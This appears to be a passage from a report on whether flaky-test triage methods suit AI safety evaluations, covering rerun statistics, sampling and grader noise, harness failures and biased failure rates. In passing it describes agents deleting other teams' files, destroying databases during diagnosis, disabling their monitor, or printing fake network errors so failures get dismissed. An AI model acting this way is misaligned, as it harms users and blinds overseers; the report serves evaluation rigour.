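share of non-flaky failures dismissed = (*F* ÷ *N*) × *R* × (1 − *P*) ÷ *P*

At the strictest setting, where precision was 98.1% and recall 42.3%, the formula gives about 80 dismissals, or 2.4%. The loosest setting's precision is only two percentage points lower, but it dismisses almost four times as many real failures. The team would have to weigh this against the extra reruns needed at the strictest setting.

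Suppose a program always recognises 75.8% of flaky failures and wrongly dismisses 9.4% of other failures, as the SAP figures imply. Its precision depends on how common flaky failures are. The table applies these rates to the proportions in three software studies and to an invented safety evaluation in which one failure in ten is a false alarm.

| Where the failures come from | Share that are flaky | Resulting precision |
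|---|---|---|
| Chromium, last 2,000 builds | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP HANA, usable failures | 74.9% | 96% |
| TELUS | 25% | 73% |
| Invented safety evaluation | 10% | 47% |

The program distinguishes the two kinds of failure equally well in every row, but in the last row more than half of the failures it dismisses are real. A company could not assume that precision measured on ordinary software would hold for its evaluations, because most failures in an evaluation may well be things the model did.

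### Were the dismissed failures real?

Some of the 310 may have been flaky after all, since a fourth rerun might have passed. An and colleagues looked into this for 82 failures that, according to the labels, the program had wrongly dismissed at every setting they tried.

The researchers first checked what had happened to the code changes. In 39 of the 82 cases, developers had reviewed the test results and merged the change anyway, which suggested they did not think the change was at fault. The researchers tried to rerun these 39 failures. Technical problems prevented them from checking 15, but all the other 24 were flaky. Therefore, at least 24 of the 82 supposed mistakes (29%) were correct.

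The remaining 43 seem to have been real mistakes, and most of them had vague error messages. The only information in one message was that one or more tests had failed. Another listed a crash or timeout as the probable cause, along with the possibility of other reasons. An and colleagues had tried to exclude such messages from the sample but missed some. They recommend extending the list of excluded messages or, better, writing tests with error messages that show what went wrong.

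This lowers the 9% estimate, but it is hard to know by how much. The 82 failures that the program dismissed even at its strictest setting are about a quarter of the 310, and nobody checked the rest. If the same share of all 310 were flaky (39 out of 82), roughly 160 false dismissals would remain, or about 5% of the non-flaky failures.

In *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such mislabelling when they trained a program to predict which failures were flaky. The average gap between the program's predicted probabilities and the results of a larger number of reruns fell from 0.320 to 0.027.

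Their system also handles a suspected false alarm more cautiously than the one at SAP. It automatically reruns the failing test instead of dismissing the failure, and sends failures that look real straight to a developer. If it mistakes a real fault for a flaky failure, the rerun may still expose it. This approach saves developers' time but does not avoid the rerun.

At SAP, later tests could still catch a fault after a false dismissal. An and colleagues applied matching only to pre-submit testing, and SAP runs further tests every day on the combined code. These would still include any test whose failure the program had dismissed, so the team might find the fault a day later. By then, other developers could be working with the broken code.

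If no later check catches the fault, users may find it. Alshammari and colleagues cite a study of the Firefox browser by Rahman and Rigby, who found that users' crash reports rose dramatically when developers ignored the failures of flaky tests. A company that used matching in its last safety evaluation before releasing a model would be in a similar position.

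## What a failure means when the model's output is random

At SAP, An and colleagues found that 24 of the failures their program seemed to have wrongly dismissed were flaky, so they counted those dismissals as correct. This relies on the third premise of the argument for matching, that a failure that does not repeat is no evidence about the version under test. The premise is usually reasonable for ordinary software, because a program should give the same result for the same input. But a fault in new code may appear only when parallel tasks finish in a rare order, and a rerun would usually miss it.

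The assumption is much weaker for a language model, because its answers depend partly on chance. Suppose an evaluation item asks for help with a fraudulent email, and the model refuses in 49 runs and writes the email in one. The network, the harness and the grader may have worked perfectly in all 50, because the model has some probability of complying. If it refuses on the next run, that refusal is another draw from the same distribution. It helps the team estimate how often the model complies, but it does not cancel the earlier answer.

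A false alarm records something the model did not do, while a rare true event is something the model did but seldom does. Rerunning the item cannot distinguish them, because the rerun will probably pass in both cases.

SAP labels a failure flaky if at least one of three reruns passes. If an item has failure rate *p* and the runs are independent, this rule would label a genuine model failure flaky with probability 1 − *p*³.

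| Failure rate of the item | Chance that three reruns clear a model failure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 99.999% |
| 20% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 27.1% |

Even if the model wrote the fraudulent email half the time, the rule would clear it in seven cases out of eight.

Signature matching would make this error last, because one pass on a rerun can put a failure's signature in the store. If a team used the method on model failures, the store would fill with unsafe behaviours that the model shows only sometimes. A later version might show one of them ten times as often, and the program would still dismiss every case.

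### Where the variation comes from

When a failure does not recur on a rerun, whether it was a false alarm depends on what changed between the two runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the sources of variation in AI agents into layers, from the choice of a single word to the state of outside databases. Four sources matter most for safety evaluations.

| Source | What changes between runs | How to hold it constant | Does it also affect users? |
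|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of each word | Fix the random seed | Yes |
| Numerical differences | Rounding in the model's calculations | Always add numbers in the same order | Yes, on most servers |
| Grader | The verdict on the same answer | Grade the saved transcript again | No |
| Environment | Websites, tools and machine load | Replay recorded tool results | Sometimes |

The last column matters most for the third premise. Failures caused by variation that exists only in the evaluation are false alarms, but failures caused by variation that users will also encounter after release are part of what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

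A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the system converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ,

probability of *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *τ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *τ*) over all tokens *j*

The setting *τ* is called the temperature. In a simplified case, only two tokens could begin the answer to the request for a fraudulent email, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal token's score is 3.9 higher. The model then complies in about 2% of runs at temperature 1 and about one in 2,400 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so the model should always refuse. The failure rate therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and a team that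 tests only at temperature 0 may miss failures that users will see at temperature 1.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that a single different token can lead an agent to run a different command, which returns a different result, which changes everything the agent does afterwards.

The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If a team reran the failed item with the same seed and held everything else constant, the model would write the fraudulent email every time, and the failure would count as real under the rule from software testing. With new seeds, almost every rerun would include a pass, and the same failure would count as flaky. The model is identical in both cases, so whether its failure repeats depends on how the team set up the rerun.

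Temperature 0 removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

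The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the resulting tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

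Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the software that companies use to run models has begun to include such methods. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a paper from November, still describes batch effects as a problem for evaluations that assume temperature 0 gives repeatable results.

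Numerical differences mainly affect close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities changed between runs on four small models. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A model that is almost certain to refuse should therefore keep refusing, while one that is nearly undecided may refuse in one run and give an unsafe answer in another. Users' requests also share servers, so some users would get the unsafe answer too, and it should not be dismissed as noise just because the model's parameters have not changed.

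Variation in the grader is different because it doesn't come from the model under test. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models judge the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. These judges compared the quality of answers, not their safety, but a safety grader's verdicts could vary in the same way. If it rates the same answer unsafe once and safe nine times, the unsafe verdict may well be a false alarm.

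A team can check a failing verdict by grading the saved transcript again. Rerunning the model produces a new answer, and a pass on that answer does not show whether the first verdict was wrong. A grader that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order in which they received the answers.

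The environment is the source of variation most like a flaky software test. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow responses, request limits and unstable outside services among the factors that can change an agent's result. They counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer. Some environments also change permanently. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that tasks can break after release when the outside software they depend on changes. A timeout that stops a run is a harness failure, but if an agent responds to a timeout by deleting somebody's files, the deletion is still the model's behavior.

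### How often safety labels change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the verdict on a harmful request changes when a model answers it repeatedly. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

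The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label.

| Model | All 20 configurations | Temperature 0 only | Temperature 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Not all of these changes were between safe and unsafe answers. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label, but the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because the models' training did not make clear whether to refuse them. Requests about self-harm were the most stable.

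At temperature 0, some of the label changes came from the grader. Larsen looked for requests to which a model had given exactly the same text with all five seeds. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. When the text is identical, any change in the label must come from the grader. The label changed for one of 643 such requests with Llama and nine of 154 (5.8%) with Qwen 2.5.

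At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 were therefore grader noise. The true number could be much higher, since Larsen could check only the requests with identical answers. If the same noise affected 5.8% of all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 changes. This extrapolation is rough, and the much lower rate for Llama shows that it would not apply to every model. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

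Larsen also estimated how reliable a single run is. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B with a different grader, the label from one run matched the majority label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of a single run, because the run being checked was one of the five that determined the majority.

A majority label is also a poor standard for rare failures. If the model refuses four times and complies once, the majority label is refusal, and any single run that refused counts as correct. The compliance disappears from the comparison, although it may be what the safety team most needs to know.

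All four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether companies' most capable models are more or less consistent. The Feynman experiment shows that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a much larger model, but it did not test refusals.

### A refusal that fails once in fifty runs

One failure in 50 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 10.6%. If the team reruns the item three times and the model refuses each time, the estimate becomes one in 53, or 1.9%. The reruns add a little information but give no reason to reduce the estimate to zero. At a rate of 2%, the model would comply with about 200 of every 10,000 such requests.

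A user can also rerun the request. For the 454 combinations of request and model that had produced full compliance at least once, Larsen calculated how many attempts a user would need on average to get it. The median was two. A rule that clears a model after one safe answer offers little protection against a user who keeps asking.

For some requests, the failures are much rarer than one in 50. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, none specially worded to defeat the models' safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

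The comparison changes both the number of answers and the temperature, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. The larger figures are also sensitive to grader mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. This grader seems to have been more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because it flagged an answer to only 17.9% of the requests.

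A short evaluation will seldom catch events this rare. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number of observations of an event falls in proportion to its probability. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would appear in a 500-run evaluation only about 5% of the time. If it does appear, a rerun is almost certain to pass, so a team following the third premise would discard evidence that it had little chance of finding.

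*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) gives a less extreme example. The researchers ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests, on two small models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures in five runs, but 790 of these produced at least one failure in another 150 runs. This grader was also imperfect, agreeing with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers.

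An isolated failure is weak evidence that the new version of a model is worse than the old one. A version with a 2% failure rate has a 36% chance of passing all 50 runs, so the old version may have had the same weakness without showing it. To find out whether anything has changed, the team has to compare failure rates, which requires more than one observation. It can do this only if it has recorded the isolated failures in both versions.

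### A dangerous capability shown once

Some evaluations measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Suppose an agent tries 50 times to break into a simulated server and succeeds once. If that success is genuine, it shows that the model can break in, despite the 49 failures. At the same 2% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

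Mustahsan and colleagues' data suggest that successes which do not repeat can be common, although their tasks were harmless. They gave agents questions from GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and the use of tools, and ran each question 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered correctly in 6.6% of runs. The researchers separated the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question, and their figures make it possible to estimate how often a success would repeat:

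chance of repeating = (variance between questions + mean²) ÷ mean = (0.019 + 0.066²) ÷ 0.066 ≈ 35%

About two thirds of GPT-4o's correct answers would have been followed by a wrong one on a rerun. Treating those answers as false alarms would have greatly understated what the model could do. For GPT-5, which answered correctly in 44.2% of runs, the same calculation implies that about 80% of correct answers would have been followed by another correct one. A capability that appears only occasionally in one model may become reliable in its successor.

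A single success still needs checking. A model that knows nothing will answer a four-option multiple-choice question correctly a quarter of the time. An agent might break into the server because somebody left the password in the task files, or the grader might record a success that did not happen. A rerun would not rule out any of these. Reading the transcript would usually be more useful, because it contains the steps the agent took.

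The success rate still matters for judging the danger. If each attempt is expensive or likely to alert the defenders, a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds nearly every time. Further runs can measure the success rate, but they cannot show that the first success was a false alarm.

### An average score on a benchmark

Treating a failure that does not recur as noise is most defensible when only the average matters. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests whether agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its published scores are generally averages over several runs of the whole task set, according to Epoch AI's *terminal bench*. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each attempted at least five times. One failed attempt therefore changes an agent's score by at most about 0.2 percentage points, which gives someone choosing between two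 agents no reason to investigate it.

The noise in such scores can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that 24 of the 25 differences between neighbouring agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard could be noise.

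The same argument could apply to safety. Gray Swan's cheating rates are averages over many runs, and a company might care only whether its own average has gone up. On that view, one fraudulent email in 50 runs is bad luck, and delaying a release because of it would be an overreaction.

This is a good reason not to investigate every failure, but it does not justify removing failures from the count. An average is reliable because unlucky failures and lucky passes tend to balance. With *n* items and *R* runs of each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as

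*σ*²_b ÷ *n* + *σ*²_w ÷ (*nR*)

where *σ*²_b is the variance between items and *σ*²_w is the variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce the second term. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, the published figures imply that variation between runs alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points with one run per question, and less than 1 point with 64. Every run contributes to that improvement, including the failures that would not repeat.

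Lucky passes inflate the score if the team deletes the unlucky failures that would offset them. Consider a model that passes each item 60% of the time. If the team reruns every failed item up to three times and counts any pass as success, the expected score is 97.4%. A better model that passes 70% of the time would score 99.2%. Rerunning shrinks the gap between the models from 10 points to less than 2 and greatly overstates how often each one succeeds.

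Researchers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which can be a sensible measure of capability if clearly labeled. In a safety evaluation, however, a model would pass under the equivalent rule if it gave at least one safe answer in four. A team interested in the worst answers users might see would need the opposite rule, which counts an item as failed if any of the four answers is unsafe.

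If something outside the model spoiled a run, removing that run can make an average more accurate, because the run did not measure the model. The team should leave it out of the total number of runs as well as the failures, because otherwise it would count as a pass.

Broadwater and Broadwater's results suggest how much a team could lose by deleting model failures. Qwen's answers were unsafe 7.50% of the time with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five runs were enough for an accurate average. In the five-run test, 771 prompts failed at least once, and the totals imply that at least 430 of them also passed at least once. Treating a pass as proof of a false alarm would have removed more than half of the failing prompts from a result that was already accurate.

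## Failures of the harness, the grader and the environment

Leaving a spoiled run out of an average makes sense only if the team knows that something other than the model spoiled it. This is easy to establish when, for example, the provider (the company whose servers run the model) rejects a request because the account has sent too many. The model never receives the prompt, and the harness records an error message from the provider's software. Signature matching should work here much as it does at SAP, because the same cause produces nearly the same message each time, and the message doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or version.

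### Errors with fixed text

Rate limits, provider outages and crashes of the sandbox (the isolated machine in which an agent works) leave errors of this kind, and they can be very common. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, they excluded about 27% of their runs because of infrastructure failures, which also included failed logins and setups that took too long.

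They did this without a signature store. Their program kept a run only if the agent passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. A list of acceptable endings needs no record of past failures, and it excludes runs with errors that nobody has seen before. However, it also excludes runs in which the agent caused an unfamiliar crash.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make scientific programs run faster. It gives an unusually full account of the runs it did not use, in a table covering eight agents that each needed three scored runs on 32 tasks.

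| What happened to the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Requests to the model kept failing after retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure caused an error during the run | 18 |
| Unexplained error | 4 |
| Grading result missing or faulty | 4 |
| Valid, but the agent already had three more recent runs | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |

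Infrastructure stopped 341 of these 1,195 runs, or about 29%. Nearly two thirds of the 341 were failed requests to the model.

Matching saves less here than at SAP, where a developer who dismisses a flaky failure can carry on without that test's result. A team that loses an evaluation run has no answer from the model, so it must rerun the item or accept a smaller sample. The match saves only the work of investigating the failure, and keeps the failure out of the model's record. In the current version of Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues choose the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is. Without such a rule, a team could keep replacing runs until it got a result it liked.

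Failed requests can look like misconduct if the harness does not record them separately. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models run the four companies in a simulated supply chain. The rules forbade a company to order more than it could pay for or more than a truck could carry, and the program recorded each attempt as a violation. In the first round, 22 of the 288 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of the 288 to GPT-6 Luna returned no usable answer. The program treated each one as an order for zero units and logged a rule violation. When Amar counted failed requests separately and ran both models again, each model had only one violation in 288 decisions.

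GPT-6 Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests per minute. They carried the HTTP status code 429 ("too many requests") and stopped once Amar's program stayed within the limit. A program that masked every number, like the one at SAP, would hide this code. If the message contained little else, the program could not distinguish a rate-limit error from a faulty request (code 400). A team adapting the method to evaluations would need to leave such codes unmasked.

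Evaluators can also be too quick to blame harness failures. Amar at first attributed GPT-6 Luna's erratic results to the failed requests, but the results also varied widely between games without failed requests. In one game, a measure of how strongly a company's orders fluctuated was 8 in the first run and 134 in the second, although the simulated customers behaved identically in both.

### Timeouts

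A failure caused by the time limit on the whole run is harder to classify, because the error text is the same whether the provider was slow, the agent was slow or the agent was stuck. In tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of the failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two harnesses ran different models.

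The researchers graded the work that agents had left when they timed out, and 11.8% of those runs passed. They also gave some agents up to 32 times as long. GPT 5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a basic one, Terminus-2, and the extra time removed most of that gap. The model could do much of the work with either harness but was slower with Terminus-2.

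Sometimes the agent and the environment cause a delay together. In one run described by Liu and colleagues, an agent rewrote a fluid simulation to use several processor threads. The task allowed only four processors, but the new program detected all 192 on the host machine by default and took 11 minutes to run. With four threads, it took 1.5 seconds. If the program had exceeded a time limit, engineers might have disagreed about whether to blame the agent for not setting the number of threads or the environment for exposing the wrong number of processors.

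Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids much of this problem by allowing eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely time out, so there are fewer ambiguous runs to classify.

A safety evaluation also has to consider what the agent did before time ran out. Suppose the agent in the build-cache item usually inspects files for 40 minutes before it deletes another team's file. With a 30-minute limit, most runs would end before the deletion, and a team that recorded them as passes would wrongly conclude that the agent was harmless. If the agent instead deleted the file after ten minutes and then timed out, the run would still be a model failure.

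### Exhausted memory

When a program exceeds its container's memory limit, the system kills it, typically with exit code 137, which also appeared in TELUS's logs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment on how such limits affect results. The company had noticed that errors in its cluster were causing as many as 6% of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks to fail. Its system gave each container exactly the resources that the benchmark specified and killed any container that exceeded them, even briefly.

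Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, ranging from these strict limits to no limits. The table shows the results for three of the six.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

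Tripling the limits removed almost two thirds of the errors but did not clearly improve the score. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. Removing the limits reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes cannot explain all of that increase. Agents with more memory could also use methods that had been impossible before.

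In one task, some models begin by installing many standard data-analysis packages. Under a strict memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the calculations with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit. The crash therefore results from both the limit and the model's choice of method.

Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their limits as infrastructure errors. Liu and colleagues score the same event as the agent's failure because they give every agent the same fixed amount of memory. Matching signatures cannot settle this disagreement, since both teams would record the same exit code. Each team has to decide in advance whether it wants to measure the agent's ability to work within the limit. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a tight limit could understate the risk, since an attacker can rent a larger machine.

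The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points on 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory.

### Empty answers and blocked requests

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in MANGO Arena because it ran out of tokens, not because of rate limits. In the first round, its answers broke off at a limit of 4,000 tokens. Amar raised the limit to 12,000, and the failures fell from 22 to seven. In each of the seven, the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and produced no visible answer. The prompts were ordinary, so Amar doubted that raising the limit again would help.

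An empty answer from a model that hits its output limit is arguably the model's own behaviour, because a user with the same limit would also get nothing. Accelerate Bench scores such runs as the agent's failure. But the harness sets the limit, and the model would sometimes have answered with a higher one. Output-limit errors and refusals make up most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its maintainers suggest that a setting they had not enabled, which allows 128,000 output tokens, might have helped Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

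In a test that uses harmful requests, an empty answer is neither a refusal nor compliance. If the team records it as safe, the measured failure rate may rise when someone later raises the token limit, even though the model has not changed.

A provider's safety system can also end a run. Anthropic screens requests with safety classifiers that are separate from the model. In Accelerate Bench, these classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, on tasks in graph processing, astronomy and plasma physics, after flagging the content as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures, which gave the model a score (the average share of running time it saved) of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks, it scored 65.6%.

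Anthropic's own harness would normally have passed the flagged requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' connection to the provider prevented this. When they substituted Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks, the score was 65.2%. A safety team would face a similar choice, depending on what it is testing. A blocked request is a valid result for a test of the model together with its safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model alone would have done.

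### Damage caused by the agent

An agent can produce error messages that normally indicate an infrastructure failure. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights and asked them to carry out 12 jobs, such as repairing networks and recovering databases. An agent with these rights can switch off a machine's network connection by mistake, and the harness may then record a refused connection, as it would in an outage.

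In one job, the agent had to recover a database whose latest changes were still in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying the log could destroy the information needed for the recovery. The researchers found this kind of destructive diagnosis in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and harness.

Gao and colleagues retry a run without scoring it if the setup fails before the agent starts. Once the agent has started, they grade the system in whatever state the agent leaves it, so an agent cannot get another attempt by breaking its own environment.

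Doing this matters even more in a safety evaluation, because damage may be what the team is looking for. Suppose an agent disables the program that monitors it, and the harness loses contact with the machine. If the team dismissed the run because "connection refused" was in the signature store, it would discard one of its most important results.

The team could reduce this risk by reading the agent's last commands before the error and by checking whether unrelated runs failed at about the same time, as they would in a provider outage. The signature should come from the harness's own error record rather than the transcript, where an agent can print any text, including a convincing network error.

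### How two benchmarks score ambiguous failures

The table compares the rules of InfraBench and Accelerate Bench.

| Event | InfraBench | Accelerate Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Setup fails before the agent starts | Retries without a score | Replaces the run |
| Provider fails after the agent starts | Scores any run that has started | Replaces the run |
| Agent runs out of time | Grades what the agent left | Grades what the agent left |
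| Agent causes the failure | Scores it | Scores it |
| Grader cannot produce a result | Gives zero and reports the run as uncovered | Leaves the run unscored |

The two benchmarks treat grading failures differently, partly because their graders run in different places. InfraBench's grader inspects the system that the agent has been repairing, so if the grader cannot run, the agent has probably broken something. Accelerate Bench's grader rebuilds the agent's program and tests it separately, so the agent is less likely to have caused a grading failure.

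Both benchmarks measure ability, so scoring a doubtful run as zero is strict, but doing the same in a safety evaluation can be lenient. If an agent crashes its sandbox during a hacking test and scores zero, the team may conclude that the agent could not have broken into the target. If the grader finds no misconduct in a run that crashed halfway, recording a pass makes the model look safer than the evidence supports. A safety team that borrows these rules would need to check whether each one makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

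### Faults that leave no error

Some faults produce only a plausible score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu of Accelerate Bench) re-examined published results from a test in which agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. A general-purpose harness called the Generalist had scored 13 percentage points lower than a harness written for the test.

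The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the Generalist often stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs, compared with 98% for the other harness. The system recorded the unchecked runs as failures. When Liu graded them, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and now describe the Generalist's published scores as a lower bound.

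Most of the gain came from tasks where an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged, including by doing nothing. But in 23 of the newly graded runs, the agent had made a change the task required, so the system had recorded solved tasks as failures.

A rerun might not have exposed this fault, because the Generalist would often have stopped in the same way again. The software rule would then have classified the failure as real, even though the model was not at fault. The same can happen when a grader consistently rejects correct answers. After Buchanan and colleagues corrected the tests for one programming task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the task's pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

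Graders can also give inconsistent verdicts, as they did in the refusal tests. For Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues regraded 173 finished programs twice, and the verdict on ten of them changed. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run on one of the attempts.

Regrading saved output can expose such inconsistency, but it can also introduce new faults. Liu regraded old transcripts from a telecoms version of the customer-service test with updated software. The software recognised one type of agent by its exact name, and it set up the wrong environment for four files in which the name was slightly different. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The software issued a warning for each failed action but printed the scores as usual. A program could have built a signature from those warnings, but only after somebody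 had noticed and understood them.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show the kind of update. If the maintainers change the agent's environment, users have to rerun the tasks, but if they change only the grader, users can regrade their existing transcripts. A team could use the same distinction to decide when to recheck its signature store.

Transcripts can also contain actions that the agent never took. The grader in the airline test determined the correct result by carrying out the correct solution in the agent's own environment, which added the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the list contained the complete solution although the agent had used no tools. In a hacking test, where the correct solution is an attack, such a record would appear to show an attack that the agent never attempted,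 and a signature built from it would describe the grader's behaviour.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines how a fault in the same family of tests could turn failures into passes. The grader applied the correct solution to the database and did not restore the agent's version afterwards. This did not affect the first score, but Chen's harness graded each run again after it had ended. The second grading compared the correct solution with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

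When Chen reconstructed the databases from the agents' recorded actions, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction changed 1,244 runs from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. Signature matching would not have examined any of these runs, because it starts with recorded failures. In a safety evaluation, they would be unsafe runs that the team had recorded as safe.

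The fault also distorted comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 34 percentage points and dropped from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 25 and moved from second to first. DeepSeek's original lead was well within the noise, but its new deficit was outside that range.

Chen then planted faults in the grader, much as mutation testing does in ordinary programs, to see whether eight checks would detect them. Some checks used runs whose correct verdict was already known. For example, a run in which the agent did nothing had to fail, and a run with the correct solution had to pass.

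The checks detected 54 of 57 planted faults. The three they missed were the same fault, a grader that suppressed its own errors, in three versions of the test. A safety team could check its grader in the same way, with transcripts that people have already judged safe or unsafe.

### The bias from dropping runs

Dropping a run can distort the failure rate even when the team is right that the run has no valid result. Suppose a team starts 1,000 runs, finds 40 unsafe ones and drops another 100 because of infrastructure errors. It reports a rate of 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%. Nobody knows how the dropped runs would have ended, so the rate over all 1,000 runs could have been anywhere from 4%, if all 100 had been safe, to 14%, if all 100 had been unsafe.

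In general, with *U* unsafe runs, *D* dropped runs and *N* runs in total,

*U* ÷ *N* ≤ rate over all runs ≤ (*U* + *D*) ÷ *N*

Chen describes a study by Gao and Zhou that reports benchmark scores as ranges of this kind. The upper end includes every run whose result could not be determined from the stored evidence. The range does not account for sampling noise, so the total uncertainty is larger.

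The upper limit of 14% is an extreme case. The reported 4.4% is a fair estimate if the dropped runs would have been unsafe about as often as the others. That is plausible when a rate limit stops a run before the model receives the prompt, but less plausible when a run crashes halfway through, because unsafe behaviour may make a crash more likely.

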